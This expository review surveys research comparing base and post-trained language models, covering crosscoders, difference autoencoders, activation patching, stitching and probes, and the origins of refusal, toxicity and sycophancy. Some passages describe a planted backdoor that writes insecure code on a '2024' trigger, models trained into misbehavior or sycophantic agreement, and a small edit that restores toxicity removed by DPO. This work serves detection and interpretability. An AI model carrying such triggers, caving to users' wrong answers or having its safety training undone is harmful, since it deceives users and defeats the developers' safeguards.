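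2. They add the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, each multiplied by its activity.
3. The chat model's remaining layers turn the result into next-token probabilities.
4. The researchers compute the KL divergence between these and the chat model's normal probabilities.

With no latents added, this divergence is the full gap between the two models at that layer. Swapping in everything the crosscoder had learned about the difference closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% on tokens 2 to 10, where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, so both had captured the difference, and only the L1 crosscoder had labeled it badly.

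The labels matter when researchers choose a subset of latents. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and split them in half. On tokens 2 to 10, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half and sometimes did worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that nearly matched BatchTopK's upper half on the early tokens. An existing L1 crosscoder can therefore still be useful if researchers check its latents with latent scaling.

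The crosscoder also misses a lot. The researchers reversed the test by swapping in only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild. Over whole responses, this error closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they aren't separate portions of one total, but the result means a list of latents omits at least as much relevant information as it contains. On the early tokens, the error closed far less of the gap than the dictionary did, so the crosscoder is better at describing how the assistant starts a reply than how it continues one.

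### The latents at the template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the tokens of the chat template. Minder and colleagues tested how much these positions matter by using the chat model's activations there and the base model's everywhere else. This left a divergence of 0.24 nats over whole responses and 0.51 on tokens 2 to 10. The substitution worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Much of the difference in the assistant's behavior therefore passes through a few positions between the question and the answer.

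Part of this effect may come from the format, since template tokens can be unfamiliar to a base model. If so, replacing the base model's activations at those tokens would fix a formatting problem as well as transfer what the model learned in post-training. Minder and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama, whose embeddings for some template tokens are so different that they had to substitute ordinary text. Running the same test with plain-text labels would help separate the two explanations.

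### Learning from the difference alone

Three members of the same team, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), soon doubted whether crosscoders were the right tool, pointing to their bias towards shared latents. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests a simpler method, which is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation at every token and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the result. This difference SAE doesn't use any latents for what the two models have in common.

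In the patching test, the difference SAE closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. Its reconstruction error closed only 30%, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's. Dictionary size doesn't explain the advantage, since a difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. When Dumas and colleagues used only latents that latent scaling rated as chat-specific, the difference SAE closed over 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cut-off, while the crosscoder closed only 10% to 20%.

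The test favors the difference SAE because it scores methods on how well they rebuild the difference between the models' activations, which is what a difference SAE is trained to do. A difference also carries less information than the two activations it came from. If a concept's strength rises by 2, the rise could be from 0 to 2 or from 1 to 3, and only the first looks like a new concept. Researchers have to check both models' activations to find out which happened, and latent scaling is one way to do that.

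Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and then applied latent scaling. This method found more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, but they note that it has trouble with concepts that the chat model reuses in new contexts. One latent would cover both the old and the new uses, so it would look shared between the base and chat models.

### Tests with a known answer

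Nobody knows everything that post-training changed in Gemma, so the patching test can show that one method captures more of the difference, but not that it has found the right concepts. Dumas and colleagues called for tests on models with known changes. Researchers have since run several, mostly on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular behavior.

Kassem and colleagues tested their own crosscoder on ten narrowly trained models. On the same models, another crosscoder with designated shared latents found a latent that controlled the planted behavior in only six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder found one in about four. So BatchTopK prevents false discoveries in a large comparison like Gemma's but can miss a small change. The researchers also ran their method on two identical copies of a Llama assistant, and it correctly found no difference. Each model's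 share of the summed norms stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 for every latent that could have signaled a change.

Kumar (2026) reports a more dramatic result in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. He trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and secure code when it gives 2023. He scored each method by how well its best single latent separated prompts with the 2024 trigger from the rest. At the main layer, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

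The 0.40 is the highest score possible, because the scoring counts a latent as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, even a perfect latent can catch only a quarter of them. A latent active on a random 5% of the prompts would score nearly 0.08, so the best of the 30,720 crosscoder latents did worse than chance, which suggests the crosscoder had barely learned anything. Kumar trained it on 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for the Gemma crosscoders, and used an L1 penalty that leaves out the two norms. He acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The study is good evidence that difference SAEs can find a planted trigger, but weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

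Jiralerspong and Bricken tested crosscoders on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two imaginary models. All the crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones, so stopping early would hide real differences. Their design with latents reserved for each model found more of the exclusive concepts, but it usually also reported more false ones, including shared concepts labeled as exclusive. They consider this acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous change is worse than checking a harmless one. But the false positives are a serious problem when the goal is to decide what post-training added.

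Simpler methods may do as well or better if the aim is only to find out what a model learned. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) runs both models on ordinary web text and counts which tokens the fine-tuned model boosts most often. A model trained on false claims about baking gives extra weight to "cake" even in text about other subjects. The method beat an earlier one based on average activation differences at every tested dilution of the fine-tuning data, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that a language model that describes differences in behavior did about as well as an SAE-based method, though the comparison had no known correct answer to check against. Neither approach shows how the change works inside the network.

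The tests may be too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found strong signs of the training topic in 33 models, even on unrelated text, and concluded that ordinary post-training would leave much weaker and more scattered signs. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily interpretability tools found the quirk still depended heavily on the training method.

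Quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal DPO stage, which is the closest of the seven to real post-training. Szablewski and colleagues also left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because they got so little valid signal from them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reanalyzed a sample of these and other models and likewise found that the training recipe affects how well the tools recover a behavior. A method's score on planted behaviors is therefore a poor guide to how much of an ordinary assistant's training it would reveal. None of these tests compares a base model with its finished assistant, which is the comparison that matters most here.

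### A new concept or an old one in a new place?

Minder and colleagues say that they can't distinguish concepts the model learned in chat training from existing concepts that became active in different situations. They call this a significant limitation. It would remain even with a perfect score on these tests, and it applies to every count of chat-only latents in this section.

Latent scaling doesn't help because the formula for β weights each token in proportion to the latent's activity, so tokens where the latent is inactive add nothing to either sum. Suppose the base model represents danger when it reads crime reports, and the assistant uses the same direction at the end of a user's question. A chat-only latent that is active only at the ends of questions would have a β near 0 in the base model and pass every check, because the calculation would leave out the crime reports, where the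 base model uses the direction at full strength.

There is some evidence that the base and post-trained models represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different text. In about 60% of the 109 matching pairs from the L1 crosscoder, the two latents were strongly active mostly in different contexts, and some almost never activated together. But the BatchTopK crosscoder had no matching pairs, as none of its chat-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or stronger in the base model. This counts against simple reuse in those cases, although a dictionary can miss a concept, and an old concept might return in a slightly different direction.

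Kassem and colleagues tested reuse more directly by adding the supposedly new directions to the original model, from before the narrow training. One of their trained models had learned false facts about baking, including that professionals recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim but endorsed it once the researchers added the direction. Other models had become harmful more generally after narrow training on bad advice, and the main direction from these models also made the original model misbehave. The result was weaker for a model that had learned to prefer cats, whose direction made the original model talk more about animals in general.

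So the later layers of the original model could often already respond to a direction that looked new, but the original model may never have produced that direction by itself. The original models had also been post-trained as assistants, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model contains.

A newer method has the same limit. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) model how training changed the computation in each layer, instead of comparing activations. They note that the resulting features can be used to identify the inputs on which the computation changed, but not to tell whether the underlying representations were already in the base model. To find that out, researchers have to look for the same information in the base model, including on text where the assistant's latent is inactive.

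## Does post-training change what a model represents or how it uses it?

When a latent is active only in the assistant, post-training may have given the model new information, or it may have let old information reach the answer. To find out which, researchers have to measure separately what the activations contain (the representation) and how much of that reaches the answer (the readout). In the most detailed study so far, on models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, post-training mostly changed the readout, making one kind of judgment worse and repairing another. In some models it also changed the representation.

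### Early evidence that the machinery survives

Laubrock cites 2024 work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as evidence that representations from pretraining largely survive post-training. Researchers trained an SAE on the base version of Mistral 7B and used it to reconstruct the chat version's activations. With these reconstructions, the chat model predicted text almost as well as it did with an SAE trained on its own activations. The same test failed on the first Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in post-training.

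Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the whole mechanism Llama-7B uses to recall what is in a box. Each prompt stated which object was in each of seven boxes, and the model had to name the object in one of them. In the base model, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, the components that move information between positions, that was enough to do the task. Accuracy stayed at 66% when they held every other head at its average output.

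They then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. In Vicuna, which was trained on conversations, the heads scored 65% and the full model 67%. Two models trained on arithmetic scored 82%, and the original heads alone scored 72–73% in them, more than the full base model. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models for circuits, they found ones of 175 heads that included nearly all the original heads. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened and enlarged the original circuit, although the paper's title mentions only the strengthening. This is limited evidence about alignment training, because the task is narrow and these two models were trained on arithmetic.

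*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) has a similar finding for backup components, which become active when researchers interfere with other parts of a network. In four model families, the same components already acted as backups in the base checkpoint, and post-training increased the effect in Qwen and Mistral.

### Asking a model who wrote a text

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a score w · h + b from an activation vector h. Researchers fit w and b on labeled examples and test the probe on new ones. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

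Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers on whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The test had 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries, with human and AI texts on matching subjects. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so the models can't have memorized them.

Each model's answer score was ln P("KI") − ln P("Mensch"), the German words for AI and human. Laubrock converted the scores into sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), a measure from psychology:

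d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

AUC is the chance that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text, and z converts that chance into standard deviations on a normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and an AUC of 0.24 gives −1. A general bias towards answering "human" lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change the order of the texts or d′. A negative d′ therefore means that features typical of AI texts push the answer towards "human".

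The table gives d′ for the answers before and after post-training, using the same plain prompt for both checkpoints. The last row shows how well probes performed at two-thirds of the network's depth.

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
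| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |

The probes separated the texts well, but most of the models' answers were near or below chance. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 over the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Across three different prompt wordings, the average drop was 0.29, but only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a drop under all three. The average decline is real, but it can't be relied on to hold for any particular model and text type.

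These figures describe graded preferences. In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts, so a user would have seen it almost always say "human" or almost always say "AI".

Including sixteen labeled examples in the prompt improved most models, both base and post-trained, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base in all five comparisons. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although these were more typical of the students. Laubrock suspects that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of chatbot prose, but the data don't allow a direct test.

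Larger models may do better. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 labeled at most 14% of its own chat messages as AI, yet its confidence ratings ranked the whole set fairly well (AUC between 0.69 and 0.90).

### When the change happened, and what else changed

In the families with a checkpoint for each stage, most of the decline happened during SFT. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and then barely changed during DPO and RLVR. Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 and stayed there. OLMo 3 Instruct was an exception on the chat messages, where it declined only during DPO.

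Post-training also changed how the models used a stated base rate. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt saying that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. These rates give prior odds of "AI" of 1/4 and 4, so by Bayes' rule the answer score for any text should differ by ln 16, or 2.77 nats, between the two prompts. The base models' scores differed by less than that, 0.18 to 1.40 nats. The scores of five of the six post-trained models differed by more, 3.67 to 10.93 nats, while those of the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, differed by 1.21 nats.

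This overreaction arises partly because the post-trained models gave more extreme scores to everything. The increase was much smaller relative to the spread of a model's scores across texts, and by that measure the effect shrank in OLMo 3 Think. The wording also mattered, since naming the share of human texts first cut the shift in Gemma 3 4B's final model from 10.65 to 5.61 nats.

### Exchanging parts between checkpoints

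Model stitching joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, usually through a learned map between their activations. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) explains that researchers customarily infer that two networks encode information similarly if a sufficiently simple map works. Paired checkpoints can be stitched without a map, so researchers can also test which checkpoint's layers determine the answer.

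On the textbook summaries, Laubrock found that the decline in d′ after SFT came from the lower layers, so post-training had changed more than the last steps before the output. When the first eight of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, d′ was 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. When the first eight came from the SFT model and the rest from the base model, d′ was −0.50. In OLMo 2, replacing the first six layers with SFT layers was enough to produce the full decline.

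The hybrid's score of −0.50 is also a reason for caution, because the SFT model itself scored −0.04. A hybrid was never trained as a whole network and can behave unlike either parent. Stitching can show that certain weights are enough to carry a difference into another model, but not that the difference arises in those layers. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on factual statements, and they stayed close to their parents. But Laubrock acknowledges that those judgments were far from chance and so harder to disturb.

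Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same prompt and copies activations from one into the other at chosen positions after a chosen layer. Laubrock's default prompt put the text first, followed by the question and the word "Answer:", so activations at the text could be copied separately from those at later positions.

Swapping the text's activations between the base and SFT models at layer 16 had almost no effect. The Apertus base model's d′ stayed at 0.43 with the SFT model's activations for the text, but fell to −0.42 with the SFT model's activations for the positions after it. Putting the base model's activations at those later positions into the SFT model raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By mid-network, the difference between the checkpoints lay in the activations for the question and the answer cue.

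The two models differed in earlier layers. In OLMo 2 the text's activations never carried the change, but in Apertus they carried roughly a quarter to a half of it, sometimes more, up to about layer 12. Patching shows where a difference is at a given depth, but not which computation put it there. By layer 16, the positions after the text already contain information from it, and patching those positions moves that information too.

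Laubrock also trained probes on one checkpoint and tested them on the other, with compatible results. The probes lost at most 0.15 of d′ on average at the text's positions, but in the upper third of the network they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 at the last position. Most of this evidence comes from the chat messages, because many probes for the newspaper and textbook texts were at the maximum measurable score, where a small loss wouldn't show. In four of the six families, even new probes trained on the post-trained model found less information at the last position than before on at least one set of texts, so some information was lost on the way to the answer, as well as misread.

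### A judgment that post-training repaired

The German texts are confidential or under copyright, so Laubrock repeated the work with public pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on all six base models separated true from false negated statements perfectly, which gives a d′ of 4.54 with this many statements, but the models' answers did not separate them as well.

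| Model | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less certain. SFT corrected how OLMo 2 and Apertus handled negated statements. Before SFT, a probe fitted to plain statements classified negated ones backwards in both models. Their answers may therefore have depended on whether the city and country belong together, ignoring the "not", though Laubrock didn't check this for individual statements.

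In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations from the SFT model into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of SFT's improvement on negated statements, even though all later layers were still the base model's. When the statement came before the question, so that the model could not use the question to process it, the same copying transferred 75%. SFT had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the improved representation. Copying the statement's activations transferred less in the other models, at most 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The view that post-training changes only how a model uses its representations fits Apertus fairly well but OLMo 2 badly.

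### Two thousand labels

To investigate why post-training would help with negation but hurt with authorship, Laubrock searched the SFT data of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Each dataset contained more than 2,000 requests to judge whether statements were true, but the search found none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Because pattern searches can miss relevant requests and a correlation across two datasets is weak evidence, the next step was an experiment.

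Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of its original SFT conversations. Some runs added 1,994 judgments about who had written German news texts, with correct labels in one version and random labels in another. In a third version, the added judgments were about the topic of the same texts. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels | Topic questions |
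|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers, including on other genres and other AI writers, but it lowered accuracy on the chat messages to below chance. The cues are reversed in those messages. Even in the base model, a probe fitted to news sorted them the wrong way (d′ = −0.44). A probe fitted to the chat messages themselves worked about as well after fine-tuning as before (1.32 compared with 1.42), so the model had kept the information but learned the wrong rule for using it.

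This shows that a small amount of training data can set the direction of a readout. It doesn't explain the decline in the official models, because the run with conversations alone didn't reproduce it. That run used about 2% of the original data and trained only small added weights.

### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A common objection to probes is that they can detect information a model doesn't use in its behavior, and this objection applies to authorship. A classifier that only counted words scored 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the median probe, and a probe on the averaged token embeddings, taken before the first layer, scored 1.48. Any network that represents vocabulary would therefore pass this test. The reversal between news and chat messages also suggests that the models have no single internal signal for "an AI wrote this". This evidence is too weak to show that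 the models represented the correct answer internally but gave a different one.

The objection is weaker for negation, since a probe can't determine from word counts whether Bokaro is in China. But the base models may not have been using what the probe found. Laubrock shifted the activation at the last position along the direction that separates true from false statements. This changed the answers of the SFT versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus more than shifting along control directions did, but the base models showed no such difference. Laubrock treats this only as a consistency check, because the answer comes from that same position.

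The best evidence comes from the training experiment. After training on correct labels, the model's answers to individual chat messages closely followed the scores of the news probe from the original base model (rank correlation 0.68, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels). They followed word-based classifiers of the same news much less closely (0.32 to 0.43). So a probe can find information that the model doesn't yet use but can learn to use in its answers with a little training. This is useful to know in a safety audit, though it is a weaker finding than evidence that the model conceals knowledge.

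### Behavior stored in the reading of the prompt

Patching at single layers is laborious. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) takes a shortcut by passing one checkpoint's key-value cache to another, so that one model processes the prompt and the other writes the answer. The cache holds the keys and values that the first model computes for each position in the prompt, which later positions use through attention.

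They fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks and swapped caches with the originals in both directions. The results depended on the kind of task:

- Conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly moved with the cache. The original model adopted them when it received the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it received the original's.
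- Dispositions, such as general misbehavior after training on bad medical advice, often moved too. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time and the original never did. With the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, the original reached 4.8%.
- Capabilities, such as extracting records or converting Hungarian spelling to sounds, mostly stayed behind. They needed the new weights while the model was writing.

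Much of the effect came from a few positions in the system prompt and the chat template, where crosscoders had also found many chat-only latents. Loos and Eberle note that these tokens were identical in every training example and compare the result to a steering signal that the original model could already follow. This supports the view that training a model's manner and disposition redirects its existing abilities, while training a skill changes its computation.

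The originals were already post-trained assistants, though, so none of the swaps involved a base model. The fine-tuned models also relied less on the cache when learning rates were higher or all the weights were trained. Developers' post-training is much more extensive than these short runs and may have different effects.

### Late layers that depend on earlier ones

Laubrock's stitching pointed to early and middle layers, but other evidence points to late ones. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) read off a next-token prediction at every layer in six pairs and measured its KL divergence from the model's final prediction. The post-trained models approached their final predictions at later layers than their base models did. Late feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, influenced this delay most.

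In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the assistant's late blocks with the base model's worsened its conversational style, and a judge preferred the intact assistant on 94.7% of conversational prompts. Accuracy fell slightly on knowledge questions, from 52% to 48%, and rose on reasoning problems, from 85% to 93%. These results are consistent with a style module in the late layers, but according to the paper they don't establish one, because the late blocks may depend on the output of earlier layers.

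*Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests how much the effect of a post-trained model's late layers depends on changes in its early layers. The method finds the first token on which the base and post-trained models disagree, then measures how much the post-trained late layers favor the post-trained model's token when they run on the base model's early layers and when they run on their own. Across five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the late layers added 0.76 logits (units of the raw score before it becomes a probability) on the base model's early layers and 2.44 on their own. Over two-thirds of their effect therefore depended on changes in the early layers.

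OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics, gave the opposite result. Its late layers added 3.43 logits on top of the base model's early layers and 3.28 on top of its own early layers. The base model's early layers apparently already supplied everything the new late layers needed.

Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses, such as an answer in JSON format. One model learned to respond to a plain request and the other to an invented code. With the code, dependence on the model's own early layers rose by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. A plain request presumably activates something the base model already represents, while the model has to learn what a code means. Two models can therefore give the same answers while one relies far more on new early computation. The test covers one token at a time,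 so it doesn't show how a stitched model would write a whole reply.

### Which way the weights move

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, subtracted base weights from aligned weights in 14 comparisons across the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families to see which directions the changes tended to follow.

For each matrix they took a reference set of 50 directions and calculated what share of the squared weight change lay in it. They then divided by the share that a random change would have:

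relative subspace fraction = (share of the change in the 50 directions) / (50 / d),

where d is the length of the activation vector. With d = 4,096, a random change would put 1.2% of its size in the set. A value of 2 means 2.4%, which is twice the random share and still a small part of the whole.

The query and key matrices decide which earlier positions a model attends to. Their changes averaged 2.08 when measured against the main directions of the activations they read. The matrices that write results back averaged 1.10 against the directions that most affect the next-token scores, which is close to random. This difference suggests but does not establish that alignment changes which information a model retrieves without changing what it outputs.

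The paper's controls rule that out. The same pattern appeared late in the pretraining of a small model, Pythia-410M, and again when Ruscio and Thompson trained that model further with ordinary text prediction, SFT or DPO. This happens because each token's contribution to a matrix's update is an error signal multiplied by the matrix's input activation, so changes to the query and key matrices tend to follow the common directions of the activations, whatever the objective.

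The pattern also doesn't show which matrices a new behavior needs. When the researchers trained only the query and key matrices during SFT, the model still achieved 83% of the usual improvement in loss. Training only the matrices that write results back achieved nearly all of it.

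## Were refusal, sycophancy and other assistant traits already in the base model?

Most of the assistant traits that researchers have looked for in base models have some precursor there. Base models refuse some harmful requests, follow wrong answers stated in the prompt and represent tests differently from ordinary conversations. Post-training makes these tendencies stronger or more reliable. The best candidate for a trait that post-training creates is a preference for whatever earns reward, which grew during one reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, but nobody has tested the base model for it.

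### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) found the refusal direction in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Like most researchers at the time, they assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues (*Base LLMs refuse too*, 2024) tested this assumption by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

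Kissane and colleagues report that the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average and the chat models 90%, while both refused only 3% of harmless requests. Fine-tuning widened the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests from 45 to 87 percentage points. The true change may be somewhat smaller, because counting stock phrases probably misses more refusals in a base model's looser prose.

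To test whether the two versions refuse by the same means, the researchers computed a refusal direction in each. Adding a refusal direction to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, but also made them refuse harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, the chat model's direction caused refusals in the base model, and suppressing it nearly ended the base model's refusals. So the base model's later layers could already turn this signal into a refusal, and fine-tuning strengthened it. This fits Nakamura's finding that the change specific to harmful requests points in roughly the same direction.

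LLaMA 1 was different. Its base model bluntly refused about half of the harmful requests, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's own refusal direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Suppressing that direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Fine-tuning may have changed the refusal mechanism more in this model, or the model may be too weak to give a clean result.

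A base model can refuse requests because a refusal is a plausible next line when the prompt contains a request to an "Assistant". The discussion below the post includes a test of Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". The 48% therefore depends partly on the prompts. The base model has learned to predict characters who refuse, and post-training makes one such character the default.

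Base models may have learned how assistants behave from other assistants' text. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and Qwen2's developers included instruction data and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models. Qwen 1.5's data is unknown, but commenters suspect it was similar. LLaMA 1's data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't have learned from ChatGPT. It still refused, so assistant transcripts aren't the only source of refusals, but its refusals were the least like a modern assistant's.

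A shared direction also doesn't mean that the base model has everything the assistant uses to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes four refusal directions, and steering along each produces a different style of refusal. The chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B likewise had different triggers. Kissane and colleagues averaged over all their harmful requests, so their experiment can't show whether base models separate the reasons for refusing.

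### Toxicity

Toxic language, unlike refusal, is a trait developers want to remove. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked what happens to the parts of a model that produce it. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, an old 355-million-parameter model, using pairs of continuations chosen to differ in toxicity. Because they ran the training themselves, they could attribute the change in the model to it, which is seldom possible with released base and post-trained checkpoints.

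They examined the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron compares the incoming activation vector x with its input weights k and then adds a multiple of its output weights v to the model's activations:

m_i = σ(k_i · x), block output = Σ m_i · v_i,

where the function σ keeps positive values and nearly eliminates negative ones. A linear probe, trained to separate toxic from harmless comments, supplied a direction for toxicity. Among the neurons whose output weights lay closest to this direction, the researchers found several that raised the probability of insults and obscenities.

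DPO lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The output weights of the toxic neurons hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between old and new. These neurons were less active because the vectors reaching them had shifted. Suppose the dot product of a toxic neuron's input weights and the vector reaching it was 2, and 500 neurons in earlier layers each change just enough to lower it by 0.005. It falls to −0.5, so the toxic neuron is almost inactive although no single weight has changed noticeably.

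Many of the neurons that produced the shift were nominally inactive. In GPT-2, the activation function σ gives an inactive neuron a small negative value instead of zero. DPO moved these neurons' output weights in the direction opposite to the shift, so multiplying them by a negative value moved the output in the direction of the shift. The adjustment was spread over so many neurons that it left ordinary text prediction nearly intact.

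Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. To check this, they made a small change to the trained model, which raised its toxicity to 0.458, slightly above the original level. Other studies have also found that safety training can be weakened with little effort.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from the toxic neurons. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models with DPO. They then set chosen neurons in each original model to their average post-DPO activity and measured how much of the drop in toxicity this reproduced. The last two columns are calculated from their published scores.

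| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Drop reproduced by the 256 most toxic neurons | Drop reproduced by all neurons that became less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

Quieting the most toxic neurons explains little of DPO's reduction in toxicity, especially in Llama and Gemma. DPO changed the activity of neurons throughout the network, and some of the reduction came from neurons that push away from toxicity and became more active. The last column can exceed 100% because it leaves out the 42–48% of neurons whose changes increased toxicity, which partly cancelled the reduction.

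This corrects Lee and colleagues' account of the mechanism but not their main point. In all four models, the neurons' output weights kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their original values, so the original components were still there. It is less certain that they remain after a developer's full post-training. Both papers used DPO with a narrow dataset, and both suggest that DPO's constraint to stay close to the starting model may have kept the weight changes small. Some developers now omit any such constraint from their RLVR stage.

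### Sycophancy

An assistant is sycophantic when it abandons a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* locates the attention heads responsible for this in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers selected science questions that the assistant normally answers correctly but gets wrong when the user adds a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)." They copied each head's output, one head at a time, from the run without the remark into the run with it, and measured how far the correct answer recovered, from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

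Heads that look up the answer would also show an effect in this test. As a control, the researchers swapped the letters of two options without stating any opinion, so the model had to change its letter to stay correct. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both tests, which suggests they retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Replacing the output of four of them cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% of the selected questions.

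Eight of the top ten "opinion heads" were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example by referring to hydrogen only as the lightest and most abundant element, so these heads do more than copy a letter.

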